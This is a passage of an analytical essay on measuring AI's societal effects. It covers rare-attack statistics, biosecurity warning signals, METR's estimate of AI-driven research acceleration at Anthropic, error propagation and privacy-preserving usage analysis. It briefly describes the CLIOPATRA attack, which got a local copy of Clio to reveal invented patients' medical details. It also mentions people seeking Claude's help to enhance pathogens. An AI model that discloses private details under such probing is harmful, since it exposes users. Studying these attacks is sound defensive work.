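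These times are also optimistic, because they are correct only if researchers know the old rate exactly. If researchers have to estimate it from records, they need about 180 years of data from before the change and another 180 from after it. If each group attacks twice, there are half as many independent events, and the 90 years become 180. The calculation also treats the new rate as constant, although AI companies release new models every few months.

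### What a quiet period shows

If attacks happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when r = ln(20) ÷ n, or about 3/n, and smaller at any higher rate, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate. Thirty years without an attack are therefore still compatible with an average of one per decade. If a certain kind of AI-assisted attack had not happened in the four years since ChatGPT's launch, the upper limit would be about 0.75 a year.

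Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. The upper limit of 0.75 attacks a year is therefore not a forecast. It is also a limit on the average over the four years, and for most of that time people had much weaker models than today's.

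The rule works only if someone would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough detection was before interpreting a count of zero. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence if 99% of residents have answered, but poor evidence if only 10% have. If doctors mistake half of all deliberate poisonings for ordinary illness, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

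### Attempts and successes

Since severe attacks are so rare, it makes sense to track earlier, more frequent events, such as attempts. But harm depends on the number of attempts multiplied by their chance of success, and AI could affect the two differently.

Counting attempts can exaggerate the danger AI adds or miss it entirely. Suppose 100 people a year attempt something with a 1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. If AI encourages another 100 people to try, but they are less able and each have a 0.1% chance, attempts double while expected successes rise by only 10%. If AI instead doubles the original group's chance of success and encourages nobody new, attempts stay at 100 but expected successes double.

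Protein design, where most of the work is beneficial, shows how much success rates can rise. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the biggest recent change in designing proteins to bind to a target was in the share of designs that work. With the best methods, that share rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. A laboratory could now test far fewer designs and end up with more that work.

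### Poison-centre calls

American poison centres advise people who have swallowed, inhaled or touched something harmful. They share their records nationally and upload new data every eight minutes, according to the *NPDS Diagram* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Software compares the calls with past patterns, so a cluster of similar poisonings could stand out within hours. Some people would already have been harmed by then, but the warning might come early enough to protect others.

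Toxicologists checked the anomalies that the software flagged from 2013 to 2018 and judged only 3.7% to be incidents of potential public health significance.

A system that searched emergency calls for signs of contaminated water did even worse. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* reports 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, all of them false. The system initially raised an alarm whenever a pattern had less than a 2.5% probability of arising by chance. At that threshold, software that makes 40 comparisons a day will raise about one false alarm a day. Most of the 85 alarms involved too few calls to concern health officials, who decided that five alarms a month was too many and looked for extra conditions to filter them out. Since nobody had contaminated the water, the record also doesn't show whether the system would have caught a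 real case.

Poison centres would struggle to identify AI's contribution. Callers can describe a substance and the symptoms, but they usually won't know where a poisoner got the idea. AI could also reduce the number of calls without changing the number of poisonings, if worried parents start asking a chatbot instead.

### Arrests and foiled plots

Arrests can reveal an attack while someone is still preparing it. But the number of plots police detect depends on how good police are at detecting them, as well as on how many plots there are. If there are 50 plots a year and police go from detecting 40% of them to 60%, detected plots rise from 20 to 30 even though the total hasn't changed, and undetected plots fall from 30 to 20. If plotters get better at hiding, police detect fewer plots while the danger grows.

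Small counts also make a rise hard to detect. Kaelber mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which people hid their locations while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Even if the yearly average were known to be five, a single year would need at least ten cases for the increase to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Investigators have one advantage over poison centres, because a suspect's phone or computer may contain conversations with an AI assistant. These can show that the suspect used AI, and for what, but they don't establish uplift, since the suspect might have found the same information with a search engine. The share of suspects with such conversations would also rise because more people use chatbots. If use in the general population rose from 10% to 60%, and plotters used chatbots at the same rate as everyone else,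 the share would grow sixfold even if AI had helped none of them.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order for research and medicine compare each ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones. They flag a match before anyone has made anything with the DNA, so a flagged order is potentially the earliest of the four warnings.

The best figures on how often such flags are wrong come from SecureDNA, a system that screens DNA synthesis orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on more than 150,000 sequences from real customer orders in the United States, Europe and China. About 96% had no match. The system matched 0.85% to a controlled organism or a human virus, and would have refused 0.27%, or roughly 400 sequences, without proof of authorisation. Of those 400, 30 were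 false alarms, all from strains or mutants missing from the public database that the system uses to recognise harmless sequences.

Other tools also do well in tests. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*, the US standards institute NIST sent developers sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. But dangerous sequences are far rarer in real orders than in the test, so a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless orders would raise about four false alarms for every correct flag.

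Even a correct flag rarely indicates an attack. NIST itself had an order flagged in June 2025 because it contained sequences from the smallpox virus, and the provider asked for further customer checks. NIST needed the sequences for materials that help laboratories check their tests for smallpox and related viruses. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences worldwide each day, along with about four false alarms.

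That adds up to nearly 20,000 flags a year, with chance variation of about 140. A statistician would need about 350 additional flags to detect a rise reliably. Presumably far fewer people order DNA for an attack, and 2% growth in legitimate research would be enough to produce the 350 extra flags. A better indicator would be the number of flagged customers who can't give a good reason for their order, but that number may be so small that the arithmetic of rare events applies to it too.

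Not all DNA synthesis is screened. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes adoption of order and customer checks as limited, mainly because of cost. Both statements can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA. If more companies start screening, the number of flagged orders will rise even if what customers order stays the same.

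An order also contains no information about AI's role. The provider would receive the same sequence whether a student chose it with a chatbot's help or copied it from a textbook.

### Wastewater

People with an infection often shed traces of it into the sewers, whether or not they see a doctor. Laboratories can test wastewater for particular viruses, or they can use metagenomic sequencing, which reads genetic material from everything in the sample, so nobody has to know in advance what to look for.

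A programme called CASPER already does this in nine American states. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the programme collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites cover 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. The programme's measurements of COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus followed the trends in other tests and in medical records.

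SecureBio (2026), which helps run CASPER, reported in March that it had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people. The fastest detection took seven days from collecting the sample to telling the local health authority. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, or to three with much more funding.

The 21 detections don't show how many cases the programme missed. SecureBio acknowledges that to work that out, researchers would have to check which monitored areas had measles when CASPER found none.

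False alarms need expert attention too. In November, CASPER found mumps downstream from an international airport, which could have looked like the start of an outbreak. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveller. SecureBio now has AI models review flagged sequences first, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

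Two measles cases in Wisconsin show how much detection depends on the test. In February 2026, a routine test found measles in wastewater from a plant serving about 30,000 people. The state health department received doctors' confirmation of the case later the same day, so the warning came only hours ahead. In another county, the same test found nothing in eight samples taken while a second patient was at home and infectious. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) explains that this patient's variant had a mutation in the part of the virus that the test recognises. The mutation was in fewer than 2% of the available sequences of that type from before the test was developed, and in 75% of those from the following months.

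Anyone who had applied the rule of three to those eight negative samples would have been misled. A second type of test and metagenomic sequencing both found the virus, but by then investigators knew it should be there. The sequencing found only five matching fragments, so it might not have raised an alarm if no one had already been looking for the virus. Investigators also tested sewage from the patient's own part of the city, and monitoring such a specific area raises privacy questions.

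Wastewater monitoring can sometimes give a longer warning. Lungfish (2025), another American monitoring project, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case to health authorities. England has a larger programme, covering about 25 million people. But according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026), it currently records whether a pathogen is present, not how the amount changes over time.

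Sequencing can also help distinguish a deliberate outbreak from a natural one. The NAO, as SecureBio's detection team was then called, developed software that looks for signs of genetic engineering. The team added three kinds of harmless, engineered HIV-derived particles to real wastewater, and the software flagged all three. For a virus shed like the one that causes COVID-19, the software should raise an alarm before 0.2% of the monitored population has caught it. In an area with CASPER's population, up to 26,000 people could still be infected before the alarm.

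Evidence that a virus was engineered would rule out a natural origin, but it would not show that AI helped, because biologists were altering viruses long before chatbots existed. To learn whether AI was involved, investigators would have to find the people responsible and their records.

### The case for acting before harm appears

None of these indicators can both give an early warning and identify AI's part in the harm. That is the main argument for acting on trials, which at least compare people with and without AI, and on capability tests, which at least measure directly what a model can do. The forecasters who saw the Active Site results put the chance of humans causing a very large outbreak in 2028 at about 0.2%. At that yearly rate, it would take about 4,500 years to confirm from outbreaks alone that the risk had doubled.

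Scharfman and Strahle (2026) take this side in *Biosecurity Strategy*, an essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. They point to AI models that outperform experts in tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and argue that the tools available to attackers are improving faster than physical defences, which take time to build. Early action has support within the AI industry. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites a public letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The letter's signatories include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on protein design.

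A safeguard can be worth adopting before anyone has proved that the danger has risen. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI has doubled the rate of a once-a-decade attack, each attack costs $100 billion, and a safeguard would prevent half of the attacks that AI adds. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. A government that waited for a statistically significant rise would give up that benefit for decades.

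Critics reply that the one-in-five estimate comes from proxies that can overstate the danger. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, describes a group of biologists who think designing viruses is too hard for AI to add anything to what the best humans can do. On this view, even governments would struggle to gather the expertise to produce one. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI did far worse in the laboratory than forecasters expected, which also gives reason to distrust tests on paper. If the chance that AI has doubled the rate is one in fifty rather than one in five, the safeguard's expected benefit drops to $100 million a year.

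The proxies can also understate the risk. The models Active Site tested are now more than a year old, and the trial's confidence interval is wide enough to include a large effect. The trial justifies giving high scores on written tests less weight, but not ignoring them.

Kaelber thinks both camps are wrong. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but can't invent new viruses from nothing or replace essential laboratory supplies. He concludes that the best defence is being able to counter epidemics of known viruses, which would be useful whether or not AI contributed to them.

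The strength of evidence a government needs therefore depends on what it wants to do with it. Wastewater monitoring is justified partly by its value in natural outbreaks. DNA screening is cheap to run, at least for SecureDNA, whose servers cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year to run, according to Baum and colleagues. A government would lose little by funding either measure, even if the proxies greatly exaggerate AI's effect.

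Restricting AI itself could have much greater downsides, because the same tools help researchers design medicines and gene therapies. Kaelber expects those benefits to arrive before the harms. He also doubts that slowing down chatbots would prevent biological attacks, because the most important design tools are other kinds of AI. A laboratory trial with people who already have some relevant skills would be much better evidence for such a restriction than another written test.

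## Can the partial evidence be joined into one estimate?

Even a better laboratory trial would cover only part of the path from AI use to its effects on the world. To cover the whole path, researchers can estimate each step separately and multiply the results, or they can measure an end product and work out how much of its change is due to AI.

The fullest attempt to work back from an end product is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's staff use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and METR examined whether all these uses together were making the company's models improve faster.

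### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, and they held about 15 interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from each main stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use for the project. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that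 conflict reviewed their work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
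| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Other reasonable analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so public releases alone would have shown less acceleration.

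This is a before-and-after comparison, with the old pace as the counterfactual. METR acknowledges that the old pace may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. It also warns that models already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The index covers well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to what the models can do elsewhere.

The method still has a large advantage over counting conversations or lines of code for measuring diffuse uplift, because nobody has to decide what each use was worth. If AI makes coding much faster but researchers then wait longer for experiments to finish, the index reflects both.

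### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR as confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but as thinking that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Raising the overall acceleration, a factor of 2, to the power of AI's share gives nearly the same answer (2^0.8 = 1.74). The result varies a lot across the values that people in the debate consider plausible.

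| Overall acceleration | AI's factor if its share is 50% | AI's factor if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

The lower share comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). A company uses computing power to test its researchers' ideas as well as to train its final models. Tadepalli argues that once AI helped researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of this research compute. Counting the growth in research compute brings AI's share below 50%.

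Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit. Suppose AI doubles the number of ideas, the company doubles its research compute to test them, and progress doubles. The company might never have bought the extra compute without AI, so one could credit AI with the whole doubling. But AI would have achieved much less with the original compute, so one could also split the credit between AI and the added compute. A government that wants to know what AI changed might prefer the first count, while one considering limits on compute would want the second.

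Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the full version.

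The 1.9 and the 80% therefore deserve different kinds of trust, because the 1.9 is a measurement with a published interval and alternatives, while the 80% is the judgement of people who saw far more than they could publish. METR itself considers the 80% substantially uncertain.

### Staff surveys and the twofold threshold

The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research could plausibly explain the speedup. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its current models pose little danger. METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them.

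The February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objects that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short.

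Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers but not the people who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could only lower the apparent risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of these exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that as a negative response. The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff read at the start that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

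METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected to the logic of the February report. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, because AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

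By August, Anthropic was addressing acceleration directly. In its public report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

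No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The interval around METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even if the analysis behind it is right, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about even. A company will probably act late if it waits to be sure of a doubling, and will sometimes act unnecessarily if it responds to any plausible one. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although the company had said only, in a securities filing that week, that it "may imminently meet" it.

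### What a fourfold productivity gain would imply

In the poll, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from AI at 4 times, a figure we can check against another kind of evidence. In the essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asked how fast AI progress would be if AI were as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything.

Greenblatt assumes that research output grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with research compute to the power 0.45. Compute limits the gain because researchers still have to test their ideas. With compute unchanged, a fourfold increase in labour raises output by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. He also assumes that research drives two-thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast as before.

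That is close to Anthropic's threshold. Greenblatt didn't believe it, but wrote that if he did, he would expect full automation of AI research far sooner. His own guess of 1.55 for the labour gain implies progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take around ten times the uplift it had observed. On his assumptions, a gain of 40 times would make progress more than five times as fast, and a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough to double it.

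These results depend on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the same formula gives very different answers with those values.

| Exponent for labour | Progress if labour gain is 4 times | Labour gain needed for 1.7 times progress | Labour gain needed for 2 times progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 11 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 3.7 times | 5.3 times |
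| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 2.8 times | 3.7 times |

If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the labour gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 times. That range is above both Greenblatt's guess in April and the 2.5 times that Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code output in July. The difference may be because newer models helped researchers much more by the autumn, the earlier estimates were too low, or METR credited AI with too much.

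Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes an even larger labour gain, of about 10 times. She starts from 4 to 9 times and raises this because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. She notes that her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the gain at about 12 times. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have overestimated AI's help before and her model is flexible enough to match many different numbers.

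### Why a society is harder to measure than a company

Anthropic's researchers largely share the goal of building better models, and the index is a rough measure of their success. The company also knows how many people it employs, how much compute they use and when they got access to each new model. A country doesn't have this information about its people, who also have different goals.

When activities don't share a goal, their total depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose AI makes a country 10% better at diagnosing disease and 100% better at advertising. With equal weights, the average gain is 55%. If diagnosis counts nine times as much as advertising, it is 19%. More data wouldn't show which weights are right, because that depends on what people value. Market prices are one possible set of weights, but they give little weight to free services and none to harms that are avoided.

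Opposing interests cause another problem. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to prepare stronger arguments, each side may be more capable than before but no more likely to win, and the judge has more to read. Within a company, such contests are a nuisance that managers can try to limit, but across a society they include elections, markets, courts and crime.

### When attackers and defenders both gain

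Computer security is a contest of this kind. Suppose the share of attacks that succeed depends on attackers' skill divided by defenders' skill. If AI doubles both, that share stays the same, so a downstream indicator would show no effect even though both sides had become twice as capable.

A flat crime rate could mean that AI has helped neither criminals nor the people defending against them, or that it has given both large gains that cancel out. The difference matters because, in the second case, crime could change suddenly if one side lost access to AI or got a better model some months before the other.

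The net effect is also much harder to estimate than either gain. Suppose studies find that AI has made attackers 1.5 times as capable and defenders 1.4 times, and that each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The ratio of the two gains is 1.07, a slight advantage for attackers. But if the two errors are unrelated, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.35 to 3.3, so even two fairly informative studies would not show which side AI helps more.

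Averages can mislead here as well, since attackers choose their targets. Suppose AI helps 90% of organisations halve the success rate of attacks on them, while the other 10% don't use it. The overall success rate falls by 45% if attackers keep choosing targets at random, but it doesn't fall if they all move to the organisations without AI.

A total for society would therefore have to measure attackers' and defenders' gains separately, then estimate the balance between them. Adding the gains together would count an arms race as progress, and reporting only the balance would hide how much each side had gained.

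### How errors build up along a chain

Where no common measure of output exists, researchers can multiply estimates for each link. Take letters that fraudsters write with AI's help, with invented figures:

- Use: fraudsters send 10 million such letters a year.
- Effect: AI's better wording brings one extra reply per 1,000 letters.
- Success: one in ten of those replies leads to a payment.
- Impact: the average payment is $1,000.

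The product is $1 million a year in extra losses. Now suppose each of the four estimates is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that there is about a 68% chance that the truth lies between half and double the estimate. This is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that people multiply. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the uncertainty of the product, F, follows from the uncertainties of the links:

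(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²

If every f is 2, F is 4. A 95% range covers 1.96 standard deviations each way, and 4^1.96 is about 15. The extra losses could therefore be from $66,000 to $15 million a year.

Measuring one link more precisely helps less than one might hope. If researchers learned the exact number of letters, the uncertainty of the product would fall only from a factor of 4 to 3.3. Researchers usually know least about the later links. If they knew three links to within a factor of 1.2 but the last only to within a factor of 5, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of 5.2, and another large trial of letter-writing would be a waste of money.

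A factor of 2 may also be optimistic. Published intervals usually describe the people in one study, while a total needs the effect on everyone else. METR's first developer trial put the slowdown at between 2% and 39%. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials might find if the true effect varied between populations as much as it does in medical and economic trials. The 95% range then runs from 55% less time to 193% more. One standard deviation of uncertainty in this single link, which was measured in a randomised trial, grows from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of about 1.6.

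### Adding an estimate from outcomes

A separate estimate that starts from outcomes can narrow the range. Suppose other researchers compare losses from scams that rely on fluent writing with losses from scams that don't, and conclude that AI adds $3 million a year, uncertain by a factor of 3. If the two estimates have independent errors, the best combination gives each a weight proportional to 1 ÷ (ln f)². The uncertainty of the combined figure is then:

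1 ÷ (ln F)² = 1 ÷ (ln 4)² + 1 ÷ (ln 3)²

This gives a factor of about 2.4. The outcome estimate gets 61% of the weight because it is more precise. The combined figure is just under $2 million, with a 95% range from about $360,000 to $11 million. That range is still wide, but its upper end is about 30 times its lower end, compared with roughly 230 times for the chain alone.

An outcome estimate also limits what people can believe about the links. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic, describing a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Someone who accepts that progress has become faster but doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to conclude that research effort now produces more than expected. At least one link must be stronger than before,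 though the measurement doesn't show which.

### Shared biases

This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. In the fraud example, one faulty classifier might exaggerate both the number of fraudulent letters and how much AI improved them. If all four errors always went in the same direction by the same factor, they wouldn't cancel. The product would be uncertain by a factor of 16 instead of 4, and the 95% range would extend about 230-fold each way.

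Bias that affects both the chain and the outcome estimate is more dangerous because it makes them agree. If both rely on the same list of suspected AI-written scams, and the list is twice as long as it should be, both estimates will be about twice the true figure. Averaging them doesn't reduce the error, and their agreement makes people more confident in the result.

A moderate correlation between the two errors also removes much of the gain. At 0.5, the best combination is uncertain by a factor of 2.8, barely better than the 3 for the outcome estimate alone. At about 0.8, the chain adds nothing. Researchers who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would still report a factor of 2.4.

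Self-reported speed, time estimates from transcripts and counts of code probably share a bias of this kind when used to measure AI's effect on productivity, because all three tend to include work that nobody would have done without AI. If all three show a large gain, they aren't three independent confirmations. METR regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and they are most useful alongside evidence with different weaknesses. A bank's record of fraud losses, for instance, doesn't depend on how an AI provider labels conversations or on whether users remember how long a task used to take. The record has gaps, such as losses that victims never report, but those gaps are unlikely to grow just because a classifier has become more sensitive.

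## Can usage records be studied without exposing the people in them?

To narrow the estimates for the first link, researchers need more detailed counts of what people do with AI, and most of that detail is in private conversations. People ask AI assistants about illnesses, debts and divorces. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10% of 5,000 Claude conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

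Anthropic's paper on Clio explains how the system lets the company study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the research on it uses the old name.

### From summary to cluster

Clio processes conversations in five steps:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out names and other private details.
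2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
5. Claude rates each description for privacy on a five-point scale, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

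Analysts see the remaining descriptions and the size of each cluster, but not the conversations. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, and 84% of a similar set about harmful topics. A run on 100,000 real conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In the earlier example of rare misuse, detecting a doubling took 160 million conversations a month. Analyzing that many would cost about $78,000 a month at the same rate, so money isn't the main obstacle.

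An automated checker found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The checker was right 98% of the time on a test set, but researchers had planted the private details in that set, so the test doesn't show how well the checker would catch kinds of leak they hadn't thought of.

Minimum group sizes alone don't solve the problem, because people can sometimes work out what Clio has withheld. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If Clio reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, the one remaining conversation must be rated high. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

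Before publishing data from three outside research projects, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result.

A more hostile test by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), reported in *CLIOPATRA*, had worse results. Using invented patients, they found that an outsider who already knew a few facts about someone could get a local copy of Clio to reveal that person's medical details. The share of patients exposed was much smaller in larger samples, but not zero. Anthropic considers this kind of interference possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that sharing results with more outsiders gives more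 people the motive and means to try it. Kairouz helped develop Google's alternative to Clio.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so both sides are arguing about how likely an attack is. Clio's protection depends on a language model following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich written descriptions.

### What differential privacy guarantees

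Google's system, Urania, does have a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, base it on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. The method adds random noise, so the same records could produce many different results. It is differentially private if the following always holds:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is the method that turns conversations into a published result, and E is any group of results it might produce. The inequality has to hold whichever set has the extra conversation.

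Epsilon (ε) controls how much the extra conversation can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0 it changes nothing, so the result contains no information about the conversations. At ε = 1, it can make a result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain conversation about leaving the company is in the data. If δ is zero, the published result can raise that to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but to as much as 60% at ε = 5.

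Delta (δ) allows for a small probability that this limit fails. A method that had a one-in-100-million chance of publishing each conversation in full, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁸. Across 100 million conversations, it would expose one on average. Providers should therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

### Known categories are cheap to count

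Suppose a provider wants to publish how many people asked for help with a tax return last month, counting each person once. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the provider can meet the guarantee by adding Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published count will be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time.

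For a common topic, the noise added to protect privacy makes no practical difference. If 10,000 people in a random sample of a million asked about taxes, the count would already vary by about 100 from one sample to another.

Privacy noise is seldom the main problem, even for rare topics. In the earlier example of rare misuse, false alarms made the difference between two months vary by about 45, and adding privacy noise to both months would barely change that. OpenAI's rule of withholding any figure based on 100 or fewer messages hides far more than noise of this size would.

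### New topics are harder to find

A provider can count tax questions only because it already knows that people ask them. Finding a new topic is harder to do privately, because even naming the topic reveals that somebody discussed it. If only one person did, the probability that the method publishes the topic must be at most δ.

A provider can ensure this by adding noise to the number of people who discussed each topic and publishing only topics whose noisy count is above a threshold, T. The chance that a topic discussed by one person gets through is ½ × e^(−ε(T−1)). Setting this equal to δ gives:

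T = 1 + ln(1 ÷ (2δ)) ÷ ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 18.7, so a topic with fewer than about 19 people will usually stay hidden.

| People who discussed the topic | Chance that it appears in the results |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% |
| 15 | 1.2% |
| 18 | 24% |
| 19 | 62% |
| 22 | 98% |
| 25 | 99.9% |

A skill that AI is spreading to a million people will easily pass this threshold, so differential privacy works quite well for studying diffuse uplift. It works badly for detecting rare misuse, because the first dozen people to discover a dangerous new use would almost certainly stay hidden. Reducing δ barely changes the threshold, but reducing ε to 0.1 raises it to about 178.

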